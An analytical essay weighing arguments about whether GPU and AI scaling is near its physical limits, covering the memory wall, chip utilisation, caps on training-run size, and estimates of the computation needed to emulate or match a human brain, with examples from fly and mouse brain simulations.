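Shrinking transistors makes arithmetic more efficient, but data still has to travel to the arithmetic units. Dettmers uses processor caches as an example. The small first-level cache and the large third-level cache use the same technology, but the large one is slower because much of it is further away. As arithmetic improves faster than memory access, designers give a growing share of the chip to memory. He argues that a designer could build a chip capable of 10¹⁹ operations per second but would have no way to supply it with data.

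Dettmers says the time and energy needed to move data grow with the square of the distance. This is true of the delay in a plain wire, because its resistance and capacitance both grow with its length. Real chips add gates that boost the signal, which makes the delay roughly proportional to distance. The energy is proportional to distance even without these gates. His argument still holds, because even a proportional delay and energy use don't shrink along with the transistors.

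Dettmers's list of one-off features includes 16-bit numbers, matrix units (which Nvidia calls tensor cores), high-bandwidth memory stacked beside the processor, circuits that copy blocks of data without occupying the arithmetic units, 8-bit numbers and 4-bit numbers. Number precision is the clearest example of why such gains run out. Going from 16 bits to 8 and then to 4 roughly doubled the speed each time, but a 4-bit number can be halved only twice more before reaching a single bit. He thinks further changes of format will only trade memory against speed.

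The date comes from a third premise, that linear progress needs exponential resources. Suppose each equal step in a model's ability takes ten times as much computation as the last. If chips deliver ten times as much computation per dollar by the time of the next step, that step costs the same as the last. If chips don't improve, successive steps cost $1 billion, $10 billion, $100 billion and $1 trillion, and eventually the money runs out. Dettmers believes that improvements in GPUs used to offset the exponential growth in computation but no longer do.

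Improvements in chips have never offset more than part of the growth in training costs. Our World in Data, using Epoch AI's database, finds that the computation used to train notable models has grown about 4.3-fold a year since 2010. If a dollar buys 49% more computation each year, which is Epoch AI's figure for the period since 2023, spending per training run still has to grow 2.9-fold a year to keep that pace. At that rate, a $1 billion run becomes a $1 trillion run in six and a half years. If chips stopped improving altogether, it would take a little under five years. Dettmers is therefore right that growth at this rate cannot last, but mostly because the rate is so high, since continued chip improvement would delay the $1 trillion run by less than two years.

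### The memory wall, one token at a time

Engineers call the gap between the speed of arithmetic and the speed of memory the memory wall. An H100 can do 10¹⁵ multiply-adds a second on 8-bit numbers, and its memory delivers 3.35 × 10¹² bytes a second. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024) divide the first figure by the second in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, which shows that the chip can do 299 multiply-adds in the time one byte takes to arrive.

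Suppose that a model with 70 billion 8-bit weights is writing a reply to one user. For each token, the chip multiplies every weight by a number it has calculated from the text so far and adds the product to a running total. It uses each weight once, so it needs one byte per multiply-add:

- Reading the weights: 70 × 10⁹ ÷ 3.35 × 10¹² = 20.9 milliseconds
- Doing the arithmetic: 70 × 10⁹ ÷ 10¹⁵ = 0.07 milliseconds

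The arithmetic units are busy for 0.07 of the roughly 20.8 milliseconds each token takes, a utilisation of a third of one per cent. The chip's caches are far too small to hold the weights, so it has to read them all again for every token, which limits it to 48 tokens a second.

Serving many users at once helps because they share each read of the weights. With about 300 users, the arithmetic would take as long as the reading. But the model also has to reread a record of each conversation for every token, and users can't share these records. When conversations are long, reading the records can take longer than reading the weights.

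Recent benchmarks show the trade-off between total output and speed per user. Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) cites results for Nvidia's Rubin system that the benchmarking body MLCommons published in November. With five requests at a time, the system produced 804 tokens a second, or 161 for each user. With 1,536 requests, it produced 48,929 tokens a second, 61 times as many, but each user got only 32, and one request in ten waited more than nine seconds for its first token. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* describe a configuration in which raising the speed per user from 25 to 260 tokens a second cut each GPU's output from about 5,900 tokens a second to 200.

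The wall has also grown higher. The table uses Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's figures for the V100 and H100 and Nvidia's for Rubin.

| Chip and format | Multiply-adds per second | Memory speed (terabytes per second) | Multiply-adds in the time one number arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| V100 (2017), 16-bit | 0.06 × 10¹⁵ | 0.9 | 140 |
| H100 (2022), 8-bit | 1.0 × 10¹⁵ | 3.35 | 300 |
| Rubin (2026), 8-bit | 8.8 × 10¹⁵ | 19.2 | 460 |

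The last column supports Dettmers, since arithmetic speed has grown faster than memory speed for nine years. The column before it does not, because memory speed rose 21-fold over the same period, with a large gain in every generation. High-bandwidth memory therefore does not look like a one-time improvement.

### What utilisation measures

Together AI's *Yes, AGI Can Happen* (2025), a summary of Fu's reply, puts chip utilisation at only about 20% for leading training runs such as those of DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4, and often below 10% for inference. Fu concludes that chips can deliver much more performance if programmers and chip designers work together more closely.

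*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the usual definition for training:

utilisation = tokens per second × operations per token ÷ peak operations per second

Training a model with P weights takes about 6 × P operations per token, plus a smaller term for attention, the part of a transformer that relates tokens to each other. The forward pass takes two operations per weight, a multiplication and an addition. The backward pass, in which the training program works out how to adjust the weights, takes four. A GPU that trains a model of 100 billion weights at 500 tokens a second therefore does 6 × 10¹¹ × 500 = 3 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. On an H100, that is 30% of the 16-bit peak but 15% of the 8-bit peak. Utilisation figures are therefore hard to compare without knowing the number format, and a developer who moves to shorter numbers can train faster while utilisation falls.

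### How much of the idle share software can recover in training

The memory wall hardly matters in training. A training program processes millions of tokens before it changes the weights, so it can use each weight many times each time it reads it from memory. Most of the lost efficiency comes from coordinating thousands of chips.

Part of it is idle time in the pipeline. Developers often give each group of GPUs a few layers of the model, and the later groups have nothing to do until the earlier ones pass on their results. To shorten the wait, the program cuts the work into small pieces and sends them through one after another:

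idle share = (stages − 1) ÷ (stages − 1 + pieces)

With 4 stages and 12 pieces, the GPUs are idle 20% of the time (3 ÷ 15). With 48 pieces, idle time falls to 6%, but smaller pieces mean less arithmetic for each weight the chip reads, and eventually memory becomes the bottleneck again. A newer schedule removes almost all the idle time by postponing calculations that no other stage is waiting for. It needs about twice as much memory, which large clusters usually have.

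*The Hitchhiker's Guide* puts the time lost to communication at 10 to 15% on 64 GPUs, and warns that placing a job at random across a 512-GPU cluster can make it two to three times slower. It targets utilisation above 40% for training. But tuning does not always help. *Characterizing the Efficiency of Distributed Training* (2025) found that larger pieces of work generally made training more efficient on a cluster of AMD MI250 chips but could reduce total throughput on some other GPUs.

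Actual utilisation can be much lower than Fu's 20%. *Anthropic in Talks With Samsung to Manufacture Custom AI Chip*, from The Information, reports that an internal memo at xAI, which has about 500,000 Nvidia GPUs, put its utilisation at around 11%. This kind of loss matters less when serving finished models, which is more predictable than developing new ones. If xAI reached 40%, it would get 3.6 times as much training out of the same chips, a gain equal to nearly four years of energy efficiency improving by 40% a year.

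So Fu is right that software can recover a good deal in training, probably a factor of two for a well-run project and more for a badly run one. But developers can use up these gains, while Dettmers is concerned with a rate of growth. At 4.3-fold a year, doubling utilisation supplies about six months of scaling. Fu also expects gains from training in 4-bit numbers, which would roughly double the speed of 8-bit training but is on Dettmers's list of one-off features. Even perfect utilisation and 4-bit training together would give a factor of ten, enough for 19 months if nobody built more or better chips, which is close to the estimate of "maybe one, maybe two more years".

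### Inference is different

In inference, the memory wall accounts for most of the unused arithmetic capacity. Based on the H100's figures, one would expect a utilisation of 1 to 9% if each read of the weights served between 3 and 27 tokens. Even a perfect program could do no better at that batch size, because the memory is already running at full speed. It is therefore a little misleading to call the chip underused.

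Programmers can still partly work around the memory bottleneck. In speculative decoding, a small model predicts the next few tokens and the large model checks all of them in a single pass. One read of the weights can yield several tokens, and the checking uses arithmetic units that would otherwise be idle. Fu discussed one such system, Together AI's Atlas, in his debate with Dettmers on The MAD Podcast's *The End of GPU Scaling?* (2026). Spreading the weights over more GPUs also speeds up the reply, because the GPUs can all read their memories at once. SemiAnalysis measured 340 tokens a second for a single user on eight Nvidia B200s running TileRT, software designed for this purpose.

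Sometimes the software doesn't exist yet. SemiAnalysis followed the large Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro for 43 days after its release. Two widely used serving programs ran it on Nvidia's GPUs from the first day, but their AMD versions still could not spread it over several machines, a gap that no property of AMD's silicon explains.

The memory wall is an engineering limit, as Taalas showed by building a model's weights into the transistors. But on ordinary GPUs, more software effort will bring the largest gains for services with many users who can tolerate slower replies, and smaller gains when a single user wants a quick answer.

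### How large a training run can become

Data movement also limits how many GPUs can usefully work on one model. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimate that a three-month training run loses efficiency beyond about 2 × 10²⁸ operations and becomes impossible beyond about 2 × 10³¹.

Efficiency falls because dividing a matrix multiplication makes the pieces smaller, and smaller pieces need more data for each operation. Multiplying two square matrices with d rows takes d³ multiply-adds but involves only 3 × d² numbers. On an H100 with 8-bit numbers, the arithmetic takes as long as the memory traffic when d is about 896. A developer can therefore split a multiplication with 7,168 rows across 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 GPUs, each with a block of 896. With any further division, the arithmetic units sit idle while data arrives from memory. The connections between GPUs are slower than memory, so they cause the same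 problem with fewer GPUs.

A developer willing to waste money can go beyond this point. When bandwidth is the bottleneck, utilisation is typically inversely proportional to the cube root of the number of GPUs, so a developer who uses eight times as many GPUs halves utilisation but still gets four times as much work done.

Latency, the delay before even the smallest piece of work can finish, sets the harder limit. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph found that no matrix multiplication on an A100 took less than about 4.5 microseconds, and they allow 9 to include the network. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* works through the consequences:

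- A model with N weights trains on about 20 × N tokens. If it processes B tokens between updates, it needs 20 × N ÷ B updates.
- Each update passes forward and backward through every layer, with two multiplications per layer in each direction. None of these can start before the previous one ends, so an update takes at least 4 × layers × latency.
- All the updates have to fit into the training time.

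Together these give

N ≤ training time × B ÷ (80 × layers × latency)

With three months of training, 4 million tokens per update, 120 layers and a latency of 9 microseconds, a model can have at most about 370 trillion weights. Epoch AI rounds this to 400 trillion, which corresponds to about 2 × 10³¹ operations. Adding GPUs cannot raise this limit, because training would still require nearly two billion updates in sequence, each taking at least 4.3 milliseconds.

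In November 2024, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph expected training runs to reach the efficiency limit in about three years. That was slightly early even by Epoch AI's own figures. The largest known run had used about 5 × 10²⁵ operations, and a 400-fold increase at 4 to 5 times a year takes about four years. The largest estimate is now 9.4 × 10²⁶, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. At 4.3-fold a year, the remaining factor of 21 would take until autumn 2028. (Epoch AI has no estimate for many of the newest leading models, so the true record may be higher.)

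Different assumptions could move that date. The limit grows with the square of the training time, so a six-month run could be four times as large, which adds about a year. The limit depends even more on how many tokens a model can usefully process between updates. A study by Zhang and colleagues, which appeared just before the paper, found that this number grows faster with the amount of training data than Erdil and Schneider-Joseph had assumed. Epoch AI calculates that this would raise the efficiency limit to about 3 × 10³⁰ operations, which training runs would reach in 2032 at the same growth rate. Faster connections between GPUs would also raise the limit. If every GPU in a cluster could communicate as fast as the eight in one H100 server, the limit would rise to 4 × 10²⁹, or to 5 × 10³¹ if latency also fell tenfold.

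Erdil and Schneider-Joseph warn that the result could be wrong by one or two orders of magnitude, and each order of magnitude corresponds to 19 months. Money may well run out first, because a run of 10³⁰ operations would have cost more than a trillion dollars at 2024 rental prices.

Their work partly supports Dettmers. They find the H100 has a lower efficiency limit than the older A100, because its arithmetic improved more than its memory and connections did. But their limit depends on current hardware and training methods, and it probably won't be reached until after the end of 2027, when Dettmers expects scaling to be over.

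### How both sides fared in 2026

Comparing chips in one number format gives evidence against the claim that they peaked in 2018. By the specifications Erdil and Schneider-Joseph list, the H100 does 16-bit arithmetic eight times as fast as the V100 of 2017, which also has matrix units. Performance per dollar rose too, because an H100 costs well under eight times as much as a V100.

Between the H100 and Rubin, energy efficiency in 16-bit arithmetic rose so little that Dettmers can fairly call it a standstill. But it roughly tripled in 8-bit arithmetic, and AI developers have mostly moved to the shorter number formats.

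Measured gains in inference are far larger than the improvements in the chips' specifications. SemiAnalysis found that Nvidia's GB300 system, which links 72 GPUs, performed up to 65 times as well as a carefully tuned H100 system when both used 8-bit numbers, and up to 100 times as well when the GB300 used 4-bit numbers. A Blackwell chip's peak 8-bit speed is only about 2.5 times the H100's, so the remaining factor of 26 must come from memory, connections and software. These maximum ratios come from the operating points where the older system does worst, and most users will see smaller gains.

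Raw FLOP/s is a poor guide to such gains, so Li (2026), in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, also counts memory and communication between chips. Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity to run AI agents, measured this way, grew 4.6-fold in a year while its computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. The average unit of computing capacity thus became about 1.8 times as useful for this work.

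Some of this supports each man's view. Fu predicted that systems would improve much faster than peak arithmetic. Dettmers had written that rack-level improvements were still important but would run out in "maybe 2026, maybe 2027". They had not run out by the end of 2026.

The largest known training run also kept growing, by about fivefold a year from the 5 × 10²⁵ operations of 2024 to GPT-6 Astra, slightly faster than the long-term trend. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record on Epoch AI's combined index of capabilities in November, scoring higher than the earlier trend for reasoning models predicted. This is what Fu's remark about old hardware would lead one to expect, but better training methods could also produce the same result, and nobody outside the companies can tell how much each contributed.

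One good year counts against Dettmers's suspicion, in late 2025, that models were already reaching a plateau. It does not refute his two-year forecast for scaling, which runs until December 2027.

His claim about ideas has held up less well. Dettmers argued that a mature field offers almost nothing but small refinements, because people have already had most of its ideas, and that even a superintelligence would fill gaps rather than extend the frontier. In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, according to OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. It is hard to call this filling a gap, since the result also settles the Kakeya conjecture, about how little room is needed to turn a needle, in every dimension, and mathematicians had proved it only up to three. The proof is much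 weaker evidence about hardware, since a model could have found it through better training on the same chips.

### Physical work

None of this settles whether AGI will happen in Dettmers's sense. He complains that people who expect AGI soon leave physical tasks and the resources a system would need out of their definition, and he considers physical work the largest part of the economy. A mathematical proof, however deep, doesn't show that a system can do physical tasks such as sewing a sleeve onto a T-shirt, which his definition includes.

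Dettmers expects robots to have a limited effect. He says they learn according to much the same scaling laws as language models, but that collecting data in the physical world is far too expensive. Specialised machines already run some factories without people and are faster and more precise than a general robot would be. He thinks many of the remaining tasks aren't worth automating, such as folding laundry, which he would rather do himself than have a robot do badly.

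These arguments depend on the price of data and the demand for robots, not on the memory wall or what happened to GPUs in 2018. If data from the physical world became cheap, for example because simulations could replace much of it, Dettmers's case against robots would weaken even if chips never improved again. If such data stays expensive, he could still be right about AGI even if Fu is entirely right about chips.

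On the podcast in January 2026, Dettmers and Fu agreed on more than the titles of their essays suggest. Both thought AI's effect would depend on how widely people use it, and both recommended working with AI agents. Fu said agents could already help write GPU kernels, the small programs that do the arithmetic. He considers writing them one of the hardest tasks in programming. Better kernels are one of the main ways to raise utilisation, so AI systems may themselves help put some of the chips' idle capacity to use.

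## Running neural circuits on graphics processors

A brain can do most of what AI developers want a computer to do, but its design has almost nothing in common with a GPU's. Reproducing one on silicon therefore involves emulation overhead, like running an x86 program on an Arm chip, but nobody has the brain's source code, and neuroscientists disagree about which of its parts matter to the computation.

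A human brain contains about 86 billion neurons, cells that signal to one another with brief electrical pulses called spikes. Spikes pass between neurons at junctions called synapses, and each arriving spike makes the receiving neuron slightly more or less likely to fire. The brain has an estimated 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses.

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) cites a 2008 estimate by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom that emulating a human brain would take between 10¹⁵ and 10³⁰ FLOP/s, depending on how much biological detail matters. One H100 can do arithmetic fast enough for the low figure, but the high figure would take a million billion of them.

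### Copying the parts or doing the job

Zanichelli and colleagues call a model of a brain an emulation only if it produces the brain's outputs through the same internal causes, at some chosen level of detail. A language model trained on a person's diary may imitate the writer well, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it will probably invent one. An emulation of the writer's brain would retrieve the memory or report that there was none. The minimum standard in the web version, *Research Report* (2025), includes nearly all the neurons, an accurate map of the synapses, and different cell types.

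An AI developer needs much less than this, because a program that does the same jobs as a brain doesn't have to share the brain's internal workings or anybody's memories.

Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, compares two ways of multiplying numbers on a laptop. The processor can multiply them directly in a few clock cycles. It can also simulate a pocket calculator's chip doing the multiplication, tracking thousands of transistors and wires. Both methods give the same answer, but the simulation takes orders of magnitude longer.

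In December 2025 Byrnes added the example of the Super Nintendo, a 1990 games console that ran at about 3 megahertz. In the 1990s, PCs running at 25 megahertz could emulate it well enough to play the games, with a few patches for particular titles. In 2011, a programmer who wanted a perfectly faithful emulator struggled to run it at full speed on a 3-gigahertz PC. Near-perfect fidelity raised the required clock speed from about 8 times the console's to 1,000 times. The gap in computing power was larger, because a 2011 processor also did more in each cycle. Another program simulated every transistor in very old games, and even the fastest PC of 2011 could not run *Pong*, from 1972, in real time that way.

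Brain models show the same steep rise in cost with detail:

| What the model reproduces | FLOP/s for a human brain |
|---|---|
| Simple neurons that add up inputs and fire at a threshold | 3 × 10¹⁴ to 3 × 10¹⁵ |
| Neurons with separate sodium and potassium currents | 10¹⁷ |
| Molecules | 4 × 10²⁹ |
| Random behaviour of single molecules | 10⁴³ |

The top two rows multiply published computing requirements per neuron by 86 billion and leave out the synapses. The bottom two are estimates by the neuroscientist Henry Markram and by Sandberg and Bostrom.

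### Carlsmith's range

In 2020 Joe Carlsmith, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, estimated how much computation would be enough to do any mental task a human brain can do. Carlsmith's summary, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, gives most weight to a method that counts signals between cells. The reasoning is that processes inside a neuron affect the brain's performance only through the signals the neuron sends, so a model that gets those signals right can leave out the rest.

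The range comes from two calculations:

- **Synapses.** 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, each receiving 0.1 to 1 spikes a second, handle 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ spikes a second in total. At 1 to 100 FLOP per spike, that takes 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.
- **Neurons.** 10¹¹ neurons, each needing 100 to 1,000,000 FLOP/s to work out when to fire, also take 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

One FLOP per spike is enough to add a synapse's weight to the receiving neuron's total, and the extra factor of 100 allows for complications. A million FLOP/s per neuron roughly covers the model with separate sodium and potassium currents, which Carlsmith expects many computational neuroscientists to consider unnecessarily detailed. Learning is a major uncertainty, but Carlsmith thinks it probably fits within the same range, partly because many of its processes are slow. Hormone-like signals and other cell types matter too, but they are mostly slower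 or less precise than spikes and so should add little computation.

As a check, Carlsmith also scaled up from software that does part of the brain's work. The image classifier EfficientNet-B2 needs about 10⁹ FLOP per picture, or 10¹⁰ FLOP/s at ten pictures a second, the rate at which people can recognise them. At the high end, Carlsmith assumes that matching human vision would take 1,000 times as much, and that the brain uses only 0.003 to 0.03% of its capacity for the task. This puts the whole brain at 3 × 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Carlsmith calls these assumptions "very made-up", so the agreement with the first method is only weak support. A similar calculation from networks that imitate the retina gives 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ FLOP/s.

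Carlsmith concludes that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough, and gives less than a 10% chance that the task requires more than 10²¹ FLOP/s.

### One gaming card

Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, gives a 75% chance that a gaming PC with one Nvidia RTX 4090, a graphics card on sale in January 2023, could run a human-level AI at human speed. To count as human-level, the AI would have to do original science as well as the mathematician John von Neumann. Byrnes assumes that researchers already know how to build such a system and have spent about three years making it efficient.

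Byrnes starts from Carlsmith's synapse calculation and takes the low end of most ranges. The better guesses, in Byrnes's view, are 10¹⁴ synapses and 0.1 spikes a second, which leaves 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ spikes through synapses each second. One FLOP per spike should be plenty, because one plausible model of a neuron's input branches needs only logical ANDs and ORs. The upper figure, 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, is close to the card's 8.3 × 10¹³. Byrnes expects to reduce the computation by perhaps another factor of 100 by programming the brain's learning method directly instead of simulating neurons, as with the calculator, but admits offering no justification for that number. The researcher known as Davidad estimates that each synapse needs about a thousand times as much computation as Byrnes assumes.

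The memory estimate is the more original part of the argument. Byrnes thinks a tenth of the cortex, the brain's outer layer, holds roughly the kind of knowledge found in a language model. One person's share of that knowledge might compress to 10¹⁰ bits, so the whole cortex would hold 10¹¹ bits, or around 10 gigabytes. Storing 100 bits every second for 25 years gives about the same total. The card reads 1,000 gigabytes a second, so it could read all 10 gigabytes 100 times a second. People also need reminding of things, which suggests the brain does not search all its memories for every thought.

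Byrnes weakened this part in June 2024, setting a new limit of 100 gigabytes, after a reader brought up Kim Peek, an American who reportedly memorised 9,000 books almost word for word. Byrnes also conceded that the original argument had confused the amount of information a brain has usefully stored with the amount it can store. A system that learns may need a lot of spare capacity to keep track of possibilities that mostly turn out to be false.

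Byrnes kept the 75% and said that the other estimates had enough slack to absorb the change. The arithmetic estimate does, but the memory estimate does not. An RTX 4090 has 24 gigabytes of memory, so 100 gigabytes would require five cards or have to be stored in the PC's much slower main memory. The claim about a single card now depends on the true figure being well below the new limit.

### Sparse spikes on dense hardware

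Jacob Cannell, who writes about brains and AI hardware, objected in a comment on Byrnes's post that the card's 10¹⁴ FLOP/s should not be compared with the brain's 10¹⁴ spikes. The card reaches that speed only in dense matrix multiplication, where it multiplies every entry in a table, including the zeros. A table of all possible connections among 86 billion neurons would have 7 × 10²¹ entries, and only about one in 74 million would represent a real synapse.

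A programmer can leave out most of the zeros by grouping neurons that connect to each other. Cannell estimates that even within such groups at most a tenth of the entries would represent real synapses, so the card would have to process 10¹⁵ entries. At 100 updates a second, that takes 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

Cannell also objects that the card's memory is too slow. Simulating a single brain, like running a language model for a single user, would use each number only once each time it was read from memory. At one byte per operation, 10¹⁴ operations a second would require 10¹⁴ bytes a second, but the card's memory delivers 10¹². Cannell concludes that the simulation would take 100 cards.

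Even 100 cards could not hold the synapses. At one byte each, 10¹⁴ synapses need 100 terabytes, while 100 cards have 2.4 terabytes of memory in total.

| What sets the number of cards | Amount needed | RTX 4090s |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic, one operation per spike | 10¹⁴ FLOP/s | about 1 |
| Arithmetic, dense matrices | 10¹⁷ FLOP/s | 1,200 |
| Memory speed, one byte per spike | 10¹⁴ bytes a second | 100 |
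| Memory size, one byte per synapse | 10¹⁴ bytes | 4,200 |
| Memory size, Byrnes's estimate of stored knowledge | 10 to 100 gigabytes | 1 to 5 |

One byte per synapse is also too low for a program that stores only the nonzero weights, because it must record where each synapse leads. Identifying one of 86 billion neurons takes 37 bits, more than four times the size of the weight. Many connections stay within a small region, so shorter local addresses would save some of that memory.

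Several AIs running on the same weights could share each read of those weights from memory, as the users of a language model do. But Byrnes expects a human-level AI to keep changing its weights as it learns, and copies that learn different things cannot share all their weights.

Byrnes's main reply is that a program does not need one virtual synapse for each real one. Suppose ten neighbouring synapses affect a neuron only when spikes reach all ten at once. A faithful copy stores ten weights and adds up ten inputs, while a rewritten program could give the whole pattern a serial number and look it up. Synapses both store information and do calculations, so the brain may need a thousand of them to use one fact in a thousand places.

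Cannell accepts that the brain's knowledge would compress to far less than 100 terabytes but thinks that using the compressed knowledge would take more computation. For example, a small neural network can store a three-dimensional scene compactly, but it has to use all its weights to work out a single point, while a large lookup table finds the point in a few steps. On this view, the brain uses more synapses to reduce computation, and a program with fewer "synapses" would need more FLOP/s.

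Byrnes tests this idea on GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020. Running it forwards and backwards once takes about 3 × 10¹¹ FLOP. If a tenth of the cortex does similar work and a thought lasts 0.3 seconds, the brain uses 3 × 10¹² FLOP per thought, ten times more. On Cannell's own figures, the two are roughly equal. Nobody knows whether one pass through GPT-3 corresponds to a thought, so the comparison is only weak evidence, but it gives no sign that having so many synapses saves the brain computation.

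Cannell is right about any program that keeps the brain's wiring, and a single gaming card could not run one. Byrnes's estimate holds only if someone finds an algorithm that does not need most of the synapses, and the arithmetic above does not establish whether one exists.

### What simulations have achieved

Measured simulations confirm that a graphics processor runs out of memory before arithmetic capacity. For a mouse brain, Zanichelli and colleagues estimate 0.3 to 4 million FLOP/s and 15 to 30 kilobytes per neuron. An H100's 80 gigabytes of memory can hold at most 3 to 5 million such neurons, while its peak arithmetic rate would be enough for at least 250 million. With its memory full, the chip would use about 1% or less of its arithmetic capacity. A whole mouse brain, with about 70 million neurons, needs 1 to 2 terabytes of memory.

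Much of the remaining computation depends on when the program updates a synapse. Most simulators advance in steps of 0.1 milliseconds and update every synapse at each step, which for 10¹⁴ synapses means 10¹⁸ updates a second. An event-driven program updates a synapse only when a spike reaches it, which by Byrnes's figures happens 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ times a second across all synapses. Few GPU programs work this way yet.

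| Simulation | Hardware | Neurons | Connections | Seconds per simulated second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fly brain | Ordinary processor | 140,000 | 15 million | 4.4–14 |
| Fly brain | 12 Loihi 2 chips | 140,000 | 15 million | 0.05–5.8 |
| Fly brain and nerve cord | 1 reprogrammable chip | 166,700 | 25.6 million | 0.87 |
| Mouse cortex | Fugaku supercomputer | almost 10 million | 26 billion | about 32 |
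| Human cerebellum | K supercomputer | 68 billion | 5.4 trillion | 578 |
| Whole human brain | 14,012 GPUs | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | 65–119 |

The fruit fly is the best test because researchers have mapped all its connections. Wang, Theilman and colleagues (2025), in *Neuromorphic Simulation of Drosophila Melanogaster Brain Connectome on Loihi 2*, ran the map on Intel's Loihi 2, a research chip whose cores each have their own small memory and exchange messages only when a neuron spikes. Each model neuron has a voltage v and an input g, and follows two rules:

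dv/dt = (g − v) ÷ 20 ms

dg/dt = −g ÷ 5 ms

An incoming spike raises g by 0.275 millivolts times the weight of the connection. When v passes 7 millivolts, the neuron fires, resets both values to zero, and ignores input for 2.2 milliseconds. One spike through a connection of weight 1 raises v by at most 0.043 millivolts, so a resting neuron fires only if about 160 such spikes arrive together.

When the team stimulated about 20 sugar-sensing neurons, only a few hundred others responded. Loihi 2 simulated a second of this activity in 0.054 seconds, 82 times faster than Brian 2, a standard simulator on an ordinary processor, which took 4.4 seconds. The team then made every neuron fire at random, and the advantage shrank as activity rose. At 40 spikes a second per neuron, Loihi 2 took 5.8 seconds and Brian 2 took 14, so Loihi 2 was only 2.4 times faster. Between 0.5 and 40 spikes a second, Loihi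 2's time rose 31-fold while Brian 2's rose by less than half, because Brian 2 spends most of its time on work it has to do whether or not any neurons fire.

A GPU that treated the fly's connections as a dense matrix would waste even more. The full table has 2 × 10¹⁰ entries, but if each neuron fires once a second, only 15 million of them are needed in that second. At one byte per entry, the table takes up 20 gigabytes, which an H100 needs about 6 milliseconds to read. It would have to read the table for every 0.1-millisecond step, so the simulation would run 60 times slower than the fly. Spikes in this model take 1.8 milliseconds to arrive, so a careful programmer could handle 18 steps per read, which would make the simulation only about 3 times slower than the fly.

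Fitting the fly brain onto Loihi 2 was mostly a memory problem. Each core has 128 kilobytes for synapses, but some neurons receive input from as many as 10,356 others. Wang and colleagues noticed that a neuron responds identically to all inputs of equal weight, so they stored one entry for each distinct weight instead of one for each sender. No neuron then needed more than 165 entries. The method makes the chips send more messages, and it works only if the weights never change, so the simulated brain cannot learn.

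*FPGAFly* (Ye, October 2026) ran an even larger map, which includes the fly's nerve cord, on one low-cost FPGA, a chip whose circuits the user can rewire. At only 80 megahertz, the chip simulated 100 milliseconds of activity in 87 milliseconds on average, and in at most 93 across 2,000 tests with images of handwritten digits. Very bright images made it fall slightly behind real time. An ordinary processor with a far faster clock takes 4 to 14 times longer than real time on the smaller map, so most of the processor's slowness comes from a poor match between program and chip, not from limited arithmetic capacity.

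Ye also had to save memory, because the neurons' states took 41 bits each, or 6.83 million bits in total, and the chip had room for only 6.27 million. Keeping them in external memory would have required nearly seven times the available bandwidth. Ye squeezed each state into 24 bits by rounding extreme values and using codes that would otherwise never occur. Afterward, only 42% of the spikes matched the original simulation exactly. But when Ye used the simulated fly to classify 10,000 digits, with a separately trained program reading the answers from 554 neurons, the compression changed none of the answers.

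The mouse simulation has far more detail. The University of Electro-Communications (2025) in Japan and the Allen Institute's *One of world's most detailed virtual brain simulations* describe a joint team's model of the whole cortex, which has 86 connected regions and represents each neuron as a tree of interacting compartments. One simulated second takes about 32 seconds to run, according to *Simulation of How Brain Works* (2025), a blog post. The simulation ran on Fugaku, which can do about 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, so it could have used up to 1.3 × 10¹² FLOP per neuron for each simulated second. The true number must be lower, but this upper bound is 300,000 times what Zanichelli and colleagues allow for a neuron with five compartments.

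The largest human-scale run in the table, by Lu and colleagues in 2023, uses much simpler neurons. Its GPUs had 16 gigabytes of memory each, or 224 terabytes in total, which leaves less than 5 bytes per synapse. At the firing rates and speeds that Zanichelli and colleagues report, each GPU handled at most 1.6 billion spikes through synapses a second. A V100, also sold with 16 gigabytes, can do up to 10¹⁴ dense operations a second. Each spike takes several operations and the GPUs also had to exchange data, but a gap this large supports Cannell's view that dense FLOP/s is a poor guide to how fast a GPU can run a brain.

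Neither human-scale run is an emulation, because nobody has a map of the human brain's synapses, and faster chips would not provide one. Lu and colleagues estimated the connections from brain scans. The largest human sample mapped down to its synapses is about one cubic millimetre, and experts had fully checked only 104 neurons in its first release. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* forecasts that a human emulation will take a few more decades.

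### AI that copies no brain

Long before the essay on GPUs, Dettmers claimed that computers could not match the brain. Byrnes answers such arguments by pointing to the price of hardware. In early 2023, anyone could rent eight linked Nvidia A100s for less than $10 an hour. Even if Byrnes's estimate were ten times too low and chips never improved again, von Neumann's abilities at that price would transform the world.

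This reply depends on Byrnes's estimate being roughly right, but much higher estimates don't put the brain out of reach either. Carlsmith mentions one of about 10²¹ FLOP/s, based on neural networks that imitate individual neurons in detail. A million H100s would match that at peak speed, and xAI alone has about half that many Nvidia GPUs. Memory and communication limits would keep such a machine far below its peak, so the claim might still hold for a detailed copy of the brain running in real time, but it would not follow for a program that does the brain's work in another way.

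Carlsmith compares the brain to an old bridge. If the bridge contains 100,000 bricks, then 100,000 are enough to cross the river, but a better design might need far fewer. Such a design exists for chess. Byrnes estimates that a network with fewer than 50 million weights can play better than any human, while a honey bee has about a billion synapses.

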